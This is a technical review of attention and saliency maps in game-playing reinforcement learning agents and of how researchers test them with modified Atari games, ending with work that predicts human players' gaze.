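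Small receptive fields do not guarantee a readable map. When Nikulin and colleagues moved the attention layer earlier, to just after the first convolutional layer, the scores held up but the maps became less coherent. Each cell there covers 8 by 8 pixels and holds little more than edges and shades, which is probably too little to tell an enemy from a piece of wall.

### How the maps compared with gaze

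Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps with eye-tracking records of people playing five of the six games. They used KL divergence and two measures suited to recorded fixations. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked, so the chance score is 0. Shuffled AUC is roughly how often the map is brighter at a point where the player looked in this frame than at a point where players looked in other frames. The chance score is 0.5, and a map doesn't score higher just for highlighting places where people look all the time.

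The two measures give different results for the Sparse agent. Its NSS is above chance in every game, from 0.51 in Breakout to 1.66 in Space Invaders. Its shuffled AUC is 0.66 in Space Invaders but between 0.45 and 0.53 in the other four games. In Enduro it has the best NSS of the five models tested, 1.59, but a shuffled AUC of only 0.53. Its map there matches where people usually look much better than where they are looking at a given moment. The drawing method, which brightens the middle of every map, may explain part of this.

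The Dense agent's NSS is below chance in Ms. Pac-Man (−0.14) and Space Invaders (−0.23). The researchers write in their introduction that the maps closely match human attention, and later that every model did better than random. Their results don't support either claim, but do support the conclusion that no model was clearly best.

### Cells that contain only what lies beneath them

Pham and Cangelosi addressed the doubt about bright cells with a design they call the Interpretable Feature Extractor. In its first component, Human-Understandable Encoding, each convolutional filter moves in steps as wide as the filter, so the patches tile the screen without overlapping and each cell depends on only one block of pixels. Two small layers turn each cell's features into a score, and the network weights the cells by ordinary soft attention without adding them together. The second component, Agent-Friendly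 Encoding, then mixes the weighted cells with a stack of ordinary overlapping filters. This mixing cannot blur the attention map because it happens after the attention is applied.

Pham and Cangelosi designed it this way because of the displacement they saw in the DeepMind agent's maps. In Space Invaders, one head's bright areas were above and to the left of the enemies, and another's were below and to the left. They attribute this to overlapping filters. An object in an overlap shows up in several cells, and maps are usually drawn by stretching the grid over the screen, which puts cells in the wrong place. They derive a formula for the displacement, which is zero when the step equals the filter's width.

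In the 2015 network, the map is off by 12 pixels at both edges and correct in the middle. Stretching the network's 7 cells over 84 pixels makes each one 12 pixels wide, so the leftmost cell appears centred on pixel 6. But its receptive field runs from pixel 0 to pixel 36 and is centred on pixel 18. The error comes from how the map is drawn, and Nikulin and colleagues avoid it by drawing the receptive fields themselves.

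Stretching does not explain the DeepMind agent's maps. That network must pad the edges of the screen with blank pixels, because its grid would otherwise be 18 cells wide instead of 20. The padding keeps each cell centred on its receptive field. Stretching would also displace every head's map in the same direction, but Pham and Cangelosi saw different directions in different heads. More likely, the heads pick up the same object from different cells around it, which overlapping filters and the convolutional LSTM both allow. In that case, the maps correctly show which cells the agent reads, but it is wrong to assume that information about an object stays where the object is.

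Filters that do not overlap remedy this. In the main version of the agent, which has no memory and receives the last four frames together, a bright block means the features came from that block of the screen. Moving objects leave a short trail on the map because they are in a different place in each of the four frames. The doubt about dark cells remains because the weights are still soft.

The remedy does little harm to performance. After 50 million frames of training on each of 57 games, the agent's mean human-normalised score was 944%, compared with 955% for an agent with attention and overlapping filters and 922% for the baseline. The medians, in the same order, were 157%, 146% and 140%. The published table swaps the labels for means and medians, almost certainly by mistake, since a few enormous scores usually pull the Atari mean far above the median. With the first component alone, the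 mean fell to 896%. Pham and Cangelosi also report higher scores than the DeepMind agent on six games, but they used a different training method, so the comparison is weak evidence about the attention layers.

They had no measure of interpretability and judged the maps by eye. They found them clear and accurate in all 57 games "regardless of the scoring performance", which is a reason for some doubt, since a bad player's map should give some hint of what is going wrong. They also trained an agent on one of two games, Krull or Hero, and ran it on the other, where the map still picked out objects. They take this as a sign that the map is reliable on unfamiliar input, but an agent that has never played a game can't have learned which objects in it matter, so the layer may simply give weight to whatever stands out from the background. In some games, including Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge, the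 agent could get stuck doing nothing and its maps blurred, so the researchers ran these games several times.

### Ten patches and nothing else

The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) discards the dark areas of the attention map. It shrinks the screen to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 by 7 pixels, taken at steps of 4 pixels. It ranks the patches, keeps the top 10, and passes only the positions of their centres to the controller, a small LSTM with 16 units. The controller therefore receives 20 numbers per frame and no pixels.

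The ranking works like a vote. From the 147 colour values in each patch, the agent computes a key k and a query q of four numbers each. Patch i then divides one vote among all the patches, including itself:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(kᵢ · qⱼ / √147) / Σₘ exp(kᵢ · qₘ / √147)

The importance of patch j is the total attention it receives, Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ. The layer uses self-attention, which compares patches with one another rather than with a query from the agent's memory.

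Keeping the top 10 is a yes-or-no step with no useful derivative, so the researchers trained the agent with a form of artificial evolution, which tries 256 variants of the network at a time, scores each by letting it play, and draws the next batch from around the best. This is practical because the agent has only 3,667 learned numbers.

Tang and colleagues tested it on two tasks. In CarRacing, the agent steers a car, seen from above, around a random track. It averaged 914, and an average above 900 counts as solving the task. In DoomTakeCover, the agent dodges fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives. It averaged 1,125, above the threshold of 750, but with a standard deviation of 589. Most of the patches it selected were on the edges of the road in CarRacing and on fireballs and monsters in DoomTakeCover.

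The researchers then altered the scenery without retraining the agent. They compared it with a world model, an earlier kind of agent whose controller receives a compressed version of the whole image.

| Task and change | Ten patches | World model |
|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, unchanged | 914 | 901 |
| Different colours | 866 | 655 |
| Black bars at the sides | 900 | 166 |
| Red blob beside the road | 898 | 446 |
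| DoomTakeCover, unchanged | 1,125 | 959 |
| Higher walls | 934 | 243 |
| Different floor | 1,120 | 218 |
| Floating text | 1,035 | 240 |

Tang and colleagues admit that they chose changes that suit their method and did not alter the objects the agent relies on. The agent failed under other changes. When they added a fake lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on the fake lane. When they replaced the grass with videos, it stopped at a cat with a white belly. When they replaced the grass with random noise, its score fell to −58.

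### What discarding guarantees, and what stays hidden

With hard selection, if the controller's memory and the ten selected positions stay the same, the action stays the same, whatever else changes on the screen, even inside the selected patches. Soft attention cannot guarantee this, because a later layer can amplify a cell with a tiny weight. The hard-selection controller receives the coordinates of a fireball but nothing to indicate that it is a fireball, and it can use the coordinates only because the ranking tends to pick out the same kinds of thing.

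But the discarded patches also affect which ten the agent keeps. Suppose the agent keeps one of three patches. Patch A's votes for A, B and C are (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), patch B's are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and patch C's are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The totals are 0.4, 1.5 and 1.1, so the agent keeps B. If A's pixels change so that its votes become (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), the totals are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7, and the agent keeps C. The controller then receives a different position and may choose a different action because of a change in patch A, which was dark both times.

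Tang and colleagues trained new agents from the start with noise in place of the grass. The version that keeps 10 patches scored 577, with all of its patches on the noise. *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020) reports that this agent seems to work out where the lane is from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen. The attention map correctly shows what the controller received. But someone who concluded that the road was irrelevant because it was dark on the map would be wrong, since the road determined where there was noise to select.

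The controller may also ignore a patch that the attention map highlights. Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, extended the design by replacing square patches with regions of similar colour, about 11 to 13 per frame. Their smallest agent passes the position of only one region to its controller. In CarRacing it scored 910, compared with 889 for the patch-based agent, which they retrained with the same reduced budget. In DoomTakeCover it scored 931 against the patch-based agent's 959, a difference well within chance. Yet it ignored the fireballs, tracked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side, which works because the monsters aim at the player's current position. Pinto and Tavares suspect that the patch-based agent may also disregard the fireball positions it receives. Scrambling those coordinates before they reach the controller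 would show whether it does, but they did not try this.

### Later designs and the price of a guarantee

One way to stop discarded regions from influencing the selection is to make the selection before the agent processes the current frame. Querido, Sardinha and Melo (2023) built an agent that chooses a region first and receives its pixels only afterwards, much as the 2014 DeepMind network did. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, compute a mask over an 8 by 8 grid from the agent's internal state at the previous step, so nothing in the current frame can affect the current mask. But the mask only dims regions, and the network also receives the mask's values, which it would need to undo the dimming. When random photographs filled the background, the mask raised the mean score over six simulated movement tasks from 397 to 490, but on plain backgrounds it lowered the mean from 777 to 708.

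A hard selection is also of little use if the discarded input can still affect the output. *Think Proprioceptively* (2026) describes a robot controller that selects image patches by a hard vote but adds a summary computed from all the patches, in case the selection loses something useful. The discarded patches can still influence the controller through that summary. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) instead describes an image classifier in which closing a patch's gate blocks the patch everywhere it could enter the computation. The paper separately tests how much this guarantee explains.

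The three main designs make different trade-offs. The Sparse agent loses nothing in score, but its map is made of coarse 36-pixel squares, and a dark square may matter as much as a bright one. The Interpretable Feature Extractor has a sharper map and scores almost as well. Its map reliably shows where the information came from, but not that the dark areas are irrelevant. The agent of Tang and colleagues uses 7-pixel patches and strictly limits what reaches the controller, but they showed it only on two tasks in which knowing positions is nearly enough. In Ms. Pac-Man, a controller that received only positions could not directly tell a dangerous ghost from one that had turned blue and become edible.

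A strict limit on what an agent sees need not lower its score on the game it was trained on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) blacked out everything in Atari frames except the objects, using a fixed procedure with no learned ranking. In River Raid, in which the player flies along a river, the agent that could not see the river scored 7,939, and the agent with the full picture scored 7,849. When the researchers changed the river's course, the agent with the full picture scored 6,689, while the other fell to 2,904, apparently because it had memorised the original course.

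Even if an agent is guaranteed to ignore the background, we still don't know which of the visible objects it relies on. In Pong, both the full picture and the masked one contain the ball and the two paddles, and agents trained on either won 21–0. Blüml and colleagues then made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent. The agent trained on the masked picture still won by 20 points on average, but the one trained on the full picture lost by about 4, because it had been relying on the opponent's paddle.

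## Testing explanations drawn from attention and saliency maps

The Pong agent that lost to a motionless opponent relied on the opponent's paddle. Its ordinary play did not reveal this, and researchers found it only by changing the game. Most published explanations of what agents do use only a map and a recording of unmodified play, and several groups have tested how reliable such explanations are.

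### Different weights, the same prediction

The best-known dispute about attention weights concerns networks that classify text. Such a network puts a weight on every word, much as an Atari agent puts one on every cell, and predicts something about the text, such as whether a film review is favourable. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) searched for other weights that trained networks could use on the same text, and often found very different ones that led to almost the same prediction. If the prediction barely changes when most of the weight moves from "dreadful" to "the", it is hard to argue that the network made it by attending to "dreadful".

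Such alternatives are easy to find when several words carry the same information, which can happen because many of these networks mix each word's features with those of the surrounding words before applying attention. If two words both have a feature value of 0.8, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same weighted sum, 0.8, as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The convolutional LSTM in DeepMind's Atari agent can likewise spread the same information across neighbouring cells.

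Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of other weights does not show that the original ones are uninformative, because a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that a network learns its attention weights together with its other layers, so inserting new weights by hand, separately for each text, may combine them with those layers in a way that training would never produce.

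Removing part of the input is a more direct test than exchanging weights. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network with an attention layer to predict steering from a car's camera images. They then masked the attended regions one at a time and measured how much the predicted steering changed. Masking some regions made no difference, and the researchers left those out of the final map.

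This filter removes bright regions that do not affect the steering, but it never masks dark regions, so it misses any that matter. It may also remove too much. If the left and right lane markings both show where the lane goes, masking either one alone may leave the steering unchanged, and the filter would then remove both.

### A hint planted in the frame

A saliency method is easier to judge when researchers already know what the agent relies on. Greydanus and colleagues set up such a case using Atari games. They ran a strong "expert" agent and encoded its most probable action at the top of each frame as a row of "hint pixels", whose brightness showed which action it was. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from the altered frames. An agent could do this by reading the hint, without learning anything about the game.

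They wanted to know whether saliency maps would expose these agents, including to people with no expertise in machine learning. They report that the maps helped non-experts reason better about the agents and let them detect when an agent was earning high rewards for the wrong reasons.

This is good evidence that blur-based saliency can reveal an agent's strong dependence on a cue and that people can recognise it. But a planted hint is an easy case because it appears away from the game on the screen and a blur can wipe it out. It also has no legitimate role, so anyone who sees a bright patch there knows that something is wrong. A misleading cue that is part of the game, such as an opponent's paddle, is harder to recognise because a sensible player might look at it too.

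### How often researchers tested their explanations

Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers used maps of game-playing agents. Of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of map, 11 used maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 such claims, all about Atari games.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that offer an explanation | Claims tested by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
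| Gradient-based saliency | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Saliency from blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Saliency from masking objects | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims assume that bright areas show what the agent is focusing on, and 40 also explain its behaviour. The nine claims about built-in attention come from Mott and colleagues and from Nikulin and colleagues. Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into Seaquest, but that experiment tested none of the nine claims, so it does not change the count.

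Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual route. The agent passed the pellet without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when it ran low on oxygen. They watched it play several more games, and it mostly died of suffocation.

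Some other claims would be hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that no obvious experiment could show this to be false. Another claim, based on the bright area moving from the road to the counter, is that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when it has almost overtaken enough cars. Atrey and colleagues suspect that researchers see a bright patch on an object, assume that the network has a concept of that object, and then credit the agent with a strategy that a person might have used.

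The survey is small, and 17 of its 46 claims come from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues. Researchers had tested 3 of the other 29 claims.

### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

To make such statements testable, Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

X is a set of things a person can identify on the screen, R is what the network has supposedly learned about them, and B is a pattern of actions over many frames. A well-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks, so that the ball gets behind the wall and knocks out many bricks by itself. In the proposed form, the bricks are salient, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and so it moves the paddle to send the ball towards the tunnel. Each part can now be tested and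 found wrong. If the bricks around a tunnel are bright because the agent has recognised the tunnel, then the bricks around a tunnel somewhere else should also be bright.

The next step is to change either the pixels the network receives or the game state, which is the game's record of the current situation, such as the position and speed of the ball. An Atari game draws each frame from this state, and the network turns the frame's pixels into action scores. A saliency method changes the pixels after the game draws the frame, so a blurred frame may not match any state of the game. If researchers change the game state instead, for example by moving the ball, the game draws a new frame in the usual way, with the ball sharp and complete.

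Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as added noise, alters the pixels but not the game state or anything a person would recognise as meaningful. A semantics-preserving change alters the game state but keeps the concept under study, such as moving the bricks and the tunnel sideways together. A "fat-hand" change (the term comes from research on causality) alters more than intended. For instance, moving the player's character closer to one enemy also changes its distance from all the others. They recommend semantics-preserving changes for testing explanations, and used Toybox, a rewritten version of several Atari games in which researchers can set the state directly.

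### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

They tested three claims on agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One agent played Breakout and another played Amidar, a maze game in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. For each altered game state, they made saliency maps in three ways, using gradients, blurring and the masking of whole objects.

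The first claim was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, and a saliency map from Greydanus and colleagues seemed to support it. In their Breakout agent, the map for the estimate of future reward was nearly dark at first. Twenty frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames while the agent dug its tunnel. Atrey and colleagues started from a similar frame, with a bright tunnel, and moved the bricks sideways. The tunnel became brighter on the map when they moved it right and dimmer when they moved it left. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original pattern. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location and that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

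This refutes the general claim, but a narrower one could still be true. An agent that always digs in the same place has no reason to learn about tunnels elsewhere, and might still aim at the tunnel it knows. The experiment also measured only saliency. To test the last part of the claim, the researchers would have needed to let the agent keep playing and count how often the ball went towards the moved tunnel.

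The second claim concerned the score display in Amidar, which was often as bright as the player's character on the saliency maps. Amidar runs the same way every time, so the agent might have learned to use the score to tell where it was on its route. The researchers either reset the displayed score to zero every 5 to 20 timesteps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, held it at one value for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and made it count down. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 timesteps.

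All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, and the two that made the score jump around clearly reduced it. But the brightness of the display changed over time in nearly the same way in every condition. For saliency from object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but its appendix table shows that three of the four are significant. All four are still weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation.

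Part of that weak relationship may come from how it was calculated. When an agent died early, the researchers kept its reward at the last value and set its saliency to zero for the remaining timesteps. Early death therefore lowered both quantities, which by itself tends to produce a positive correlation. The p-values also correspond to about 1,000 independent measurements, but successive timesteps of a game are far from independent.

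The score display was bright on the map, and tampering with it changed the agent's results, so the agent did depend on it. The experiment therefore does not show that the map was wrong, but the map could not show how the agent depended on the display. The display could be equally bright for an agent that used the score to find its place on a route and for one that was merely thrown off by unfamiliar digits. The map also did not show which changes would do the most harm.

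The third claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to identify nearby enemies in order to avoid them. It was based on the maps, where enemies seemed to brighten as they approached. The researchers first recorded 1,000 frames of normal play and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its brightness on the map. They then moved salient enemies closer or farther away.

Atrey and colleagues report no correlation in either case for any kind of map, but their tables are less tidy. In normal play, the maps made by blurring had negative correlations for all five enemies, between −0.19 and −0.32, with p-values far below 0.001. Nearby enemies really were somewhat brighter in these maps, as the researchers had thought when they watched them. The maps made by masking objects had no consistent pattern. One enemy was brighter when close (−0.275), another when far away (0.119), and most of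 the others showed next to nothing. (The table also lists a correlation of −0.298 with a p-value of 0.35, which cannot both be right for 1,000 frames. The correlation is probably a misprint for −0.030.)

When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, the pattern largely disappeared. With object masking, all five correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was significant. With blurring, only one correlation was significant, at −0.126. Distance by itself had little effect on brightness, so the pattern in normal play probably came from something that accompanies closeness, such as the part of the maze where the player and the enemies tend to meet. Observation alone would have supported the claim for one kind of map, which is a better argument for interventions than the paper's own summary gives. The interventions have less statistical power for four of the enemies, because those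 were salient less often and provided fewer frames.

As in the Breakout study, the researchers measured saliency but not collision avoidance, the behaviour the claim was about. An agent that tracked every enemy, near or far, could avoid them all without any enemy growing brighter on the saliency map as it approached.

Atrey and colleagues conclude from the three studies that saliency maps are a tool for exploration rather than explanation. A map can suggest hypotheses, but these still need to be tested. The experiments cover one algorithm and two games, and the researchers describe their choice of agent as arbitrary because they meant to demonstrate a method. They used saliency maps computed from outside the network, so the results do not show how a built-in attention map would perform. The method also would not transfer easily to DeepMind's attention agent, which has two layers with memory.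 The researchers warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory, since such an agent can carry information from one altered state to the next.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest case of a map that suggested the wrong explanation comes from Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found it using an agent designed to be interpretable. The agent receives a list of the objects on the screen and their positions instead of pixels. It computes relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them, and a decision tree uses those relations to choose each action through a chain of comparisons that a person can follow.

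For a Pong agent that played well, this chain led to the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles. The reason is that the game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Over 100,000 frames of random play, Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the Atari screen, so they think the paddle may have been the more reliable cue.

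They call the problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested a similar one. That study used its own version of Pong with two kinds of opponent. One always followed the ball, while the other followed it only when it was approaching and otherwise moved at random. The agent did surprisingly poorly against the second opponent, and the study suggested that agents facing the first opponent use its paddle as an additional indicator of the ball's position.

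Delfosse and colleagues then asked whether ordinary agents, which learn from pixels, had picked up the same habit. Before they changed anything, they made importance maps of agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, which highlighted the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle. A person seeing these maps would probably conclude that the agent was following the ball and aiming past the opponent. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

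Hiding the opponent changes the picture but not the game state, and one objection is that the agents had never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle. Freezing the opponent while the ball approaches the agent avoids this problem because every object still looks normal. It removes only the link between the opponent's position and the ball's. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on agents trained with six algorithms. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and the first player to reach 21 points wins.

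| Training algorithm | Normal opponent | Opponent that stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing heavily, although the change makes the game no harder for anyone who watches the ball. The scores of the agents trained with IMPALA, which also uses a different network, fell little or not at all, with 95% intervals of 7 to 11 points before the change and 1 to 10 after it. Agents therefore often learn the shortcut, but not always.

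Delfosse and colleagues think the result casts serious doubt on how faithful and how detailed such maps are. The second criticism is better supported than the first. The maps marked the opponent's paddle as important, and it was. Whether they were wrong about the ball is less certain, because a simple agent could use both. Suppose it moves its paddle towards a target height t that blends the height of the ball, b, with the height of the opponent's paddle, o:

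t = ab + (1 − a)o

In normal play the two heights are nearly equal. If the ball is at 100 and the opponent at 98, the target is between 98 and 100 for any value of a from 0 to 1, so the agent returns the ball and the reward doesn't favour any of these values. If the opponent stands still at 40 while the ball is at 100, an agent with a = 0.5 moves to 70 and misses by 30 pixels. A saliency map of this agent would be equally bright on the ball and the opponent's paddle, and it would be faithful, but it would be a mistake to assume from the bright ball that the agent can play by the ball alone.

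Researchers could test whether the real agents used the ball at all by hiding it and leaving the opponent visible. If the agents played as well as before, the bright patch on the ball would itself have been misleading. Delfosse and colleagues do not report this test.

Because the agent was readable, the researchers could easily remove the shortcut by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining the agent. The retrained agent scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. An agent that learns from pixels has no such list, and its designers cannot tell from a map with three bright objects which one to remove.

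Greydanus and colleagues suggested that their Pong agent, whose map did not highlight the ball, had memorised a series of moves. Atrey and colleagues list this among the untested claims. Hiding or freezing the opponent would show whether the agent relied on the opponent's paddle instead.

### Modified games from 2025 and 2026

The motionless opponent is one of more than 224 modifications in HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games that Blüml and colleagues released. Most of them overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs. To test whether a modification makes a game harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a modified version for another 15.

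People scored higher on the modified version in 13 games and lower in two, while the agents mostly did worse. Even the IMPALA agents, the most robust of those trained on pixels, lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the researchers stopped all the cars. The DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0 and the PPO agent's from 31 to about 8, while the IMPALA agent's rose from 33 to 35. In Boxing, painting the agent's character red lowered the PPO agent's score from 99 to −1.

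The comparison somewhat favors the people. They were beginners who had more practice by the time they reached the modified version, and they could adapt during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. But these advantages can hardly explain why an agent that crosses a road full of moving cars fails to cross one where nothing moves.

A score can also fall for reasons other than a misleading visual cue. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a young kangaroo, but agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. When the researchers removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. A saliency map of the original agent might correctly have highlighted the monkeys, but no map of a single frame would make it obvious that the agent had learned a different goal. In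 River Raid, one modification lets the agent fire only when it cannot avoid an obstacle, which removes a source of points regardless of what the agent is looking at.

The Pong test is more informative than a broad set of modifications, which can show that an agent is fragile without showing which cue it depended on. The researchers tested a specific claim, that the agent used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, by changing only the link between the paddle and the ball.

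Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, made such tests much cheaper. They rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor, and so that researchers can change the rules in the source code. This allows changes that overwriting the console's memory does not, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They measure the effect of a modification as

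PC = [(S_mod − R_mod) − (S_org − R_org)] / |S_org − R_org|

where S is the agent's score, R is the score of random play, and the labels refer to the modified and original games. Zero means no change, and −1 means that the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play. For the PPO agent in Pong, which went from 18 to −15, the result is about −0.85 if random play scores −20.7 in both versions.

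They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rewritten games and tested them on the modified versions without further training. Performance fell under most of the modifications, including some that made the game simpler or only replaced the pictures of the objects. They made no saliency maps, so the results do not show whether a map would have predicted the failures. They also caution that some modifications change the aim or difficulty of a game and are not fair tests of what an agent has learned. Evaluation on all the modified games took two hours of processor time, so computing time is no longer much of a reason to leave a claim untested.

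Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) combined saliency maps with modified games in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their results are the best evidence that a saliency map can predict a failure. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. They made the maps mainly with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer, back to the pixels. They summed the values over each object and averaged them over a fixed set of 50 frames. This gives each object a share of the total, which is easier to compare between agents than a collection of pictures.

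Early in training, all the agents shifted focus from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle. Later, the bricks' share rose again to about 60% in agents trained with DQN and a related algorithm, QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. Skill alone does not explain the difference, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO agents all reached similar scores of about 400.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, but the A2C and PPO agents were hardly affected. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels to the bricks, and no agent's performance dropped. Maps made with three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks, so the finding was not specific to one method.

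A second experiment used a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball affected the score, while in another the agent also earned a reward for hitting the second. Beylier and colleagues gave 20 trained agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. Unlike the ball and the opponent's paddle in ordinary Pong, the two balls call for different movements, so an agent's choice shows which one matters more to it. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. In the first variant, the agents still sometimes played the second ball, which had kept some of its saliency even though it did not affect the score.

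These maps predicted which agents would depend on the bricks, but not what the agents used the bricks for or why a new colour was so damaging. The prediction may not hold for other agents trained with the same algorithm. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks in Breakout red, their DQN agents scored 144, compared with 123 on the original game, a difference well within chance. The two studies used separately trained agents and may have used different colours, so they do not contradict each other. But researchers cannot use a high share for the bricks in one set of DQN agents to predict what another set will do, so they would have to map and test the agents they want to explain.

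## Learning where people look from Atari eye-tracking data

The maps discussed so far come from the agents. Researchers can also start from people by recording where human players look, training a network to predict it, and using the predictions to help an agent imitate those players. In *AGIL* (Attention Guided Imitation Learning), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced what they believe is the first system of this kind.

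### Games that wait for the player

Three amateurs played eight Atari games while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second. They sat 78.7 cm from a screen 64.6 cm wide, which filled 44.6 by 28.5 degrees of their visual field. The average gaze error was 0.44 degrees, or about 2 pixels horizontally or 3 vertically in the game's 160 by 210 pixel image. They played for 1,335 minutes in total, producing 1,576,843 frames. The researchers excluded the 5% of frames that lacked usable gaze data, which was mostly due to blinks, glances off the screen or tracker errors.

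An Atari game normally runs at 60 frames a second, but in this study it advanced only when the player pressed or held down a key. *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019) is a larger dataset recorded in the same way, at up to 20 frames a second. The pacing matters because people take about 250 to 300 milliseconds to react. In one of the paper's examples, from Breakout at full speed, the player moved the paddle left 287 milliseconds after the frame that called for it, by which time the game had advanced 17 frames. The recording pairs "left" with the later frame, so an imitation learner would learn to respond to the wrong frame.

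At full speed, players also have too little time to look. In a Freeway example, a player was watching one car when another hit the chicken 205 milliseconds later, before the player's eyes could move to it. Some decisions need several fixations. In Frostbite, a player needed one fixation and 217 milliseconds for a simple position, but several eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds for a complicated one. If the game had not waited, the recording would have missed most of those eye movements.

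Zhang and colleagues write that this pacing ensures that each action matches its frame, but that is true only when the player stops to decide. Their dataset has nearly 8 million frames in 117 hours, or about 19 a second, so the players must have held a key down most of the time. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) examined three of the games and found that most frames were on the screen for only the default 50 milliseconds. The players' pauses were mostly short and came mainly in complex situations. At that speed, a 250-millisecond reaction time still spans five frames, compared with 15 at full speed, so the pacing reduces the mismatch but does not remove it.

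### Predicting where a player looks

The gaze network has three channels. One takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. Another takes the optical flow, an estimate of how far and in what direction each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. The third takes a low-level saliency map from the classic Itti-Koch model, which marks places that stand out in colour, brightness or orientation. In each channel, convolutional layers reduce the input to a coarse grid and further layers enlarge it into a map. The network averages the three maps.

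The network is trained to predict a gaze map with the usual blur of one degree. The training loss is the KL divergence between the predicted map and the target map, with a tiny constant added to keep the loss finite where the network predicts zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each game and tested it on play left out of its training data. They also tried leaving out channels, and the version that used the frames and the optical flow did best overall. Its AUC ranged from 0.935 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.988 in Enduro. AUC is roughly how often the map is brighter at a point where the player looked than at a point elsewhere on the screen. Every version that received the frames had an AUC above 0.93 in every game.

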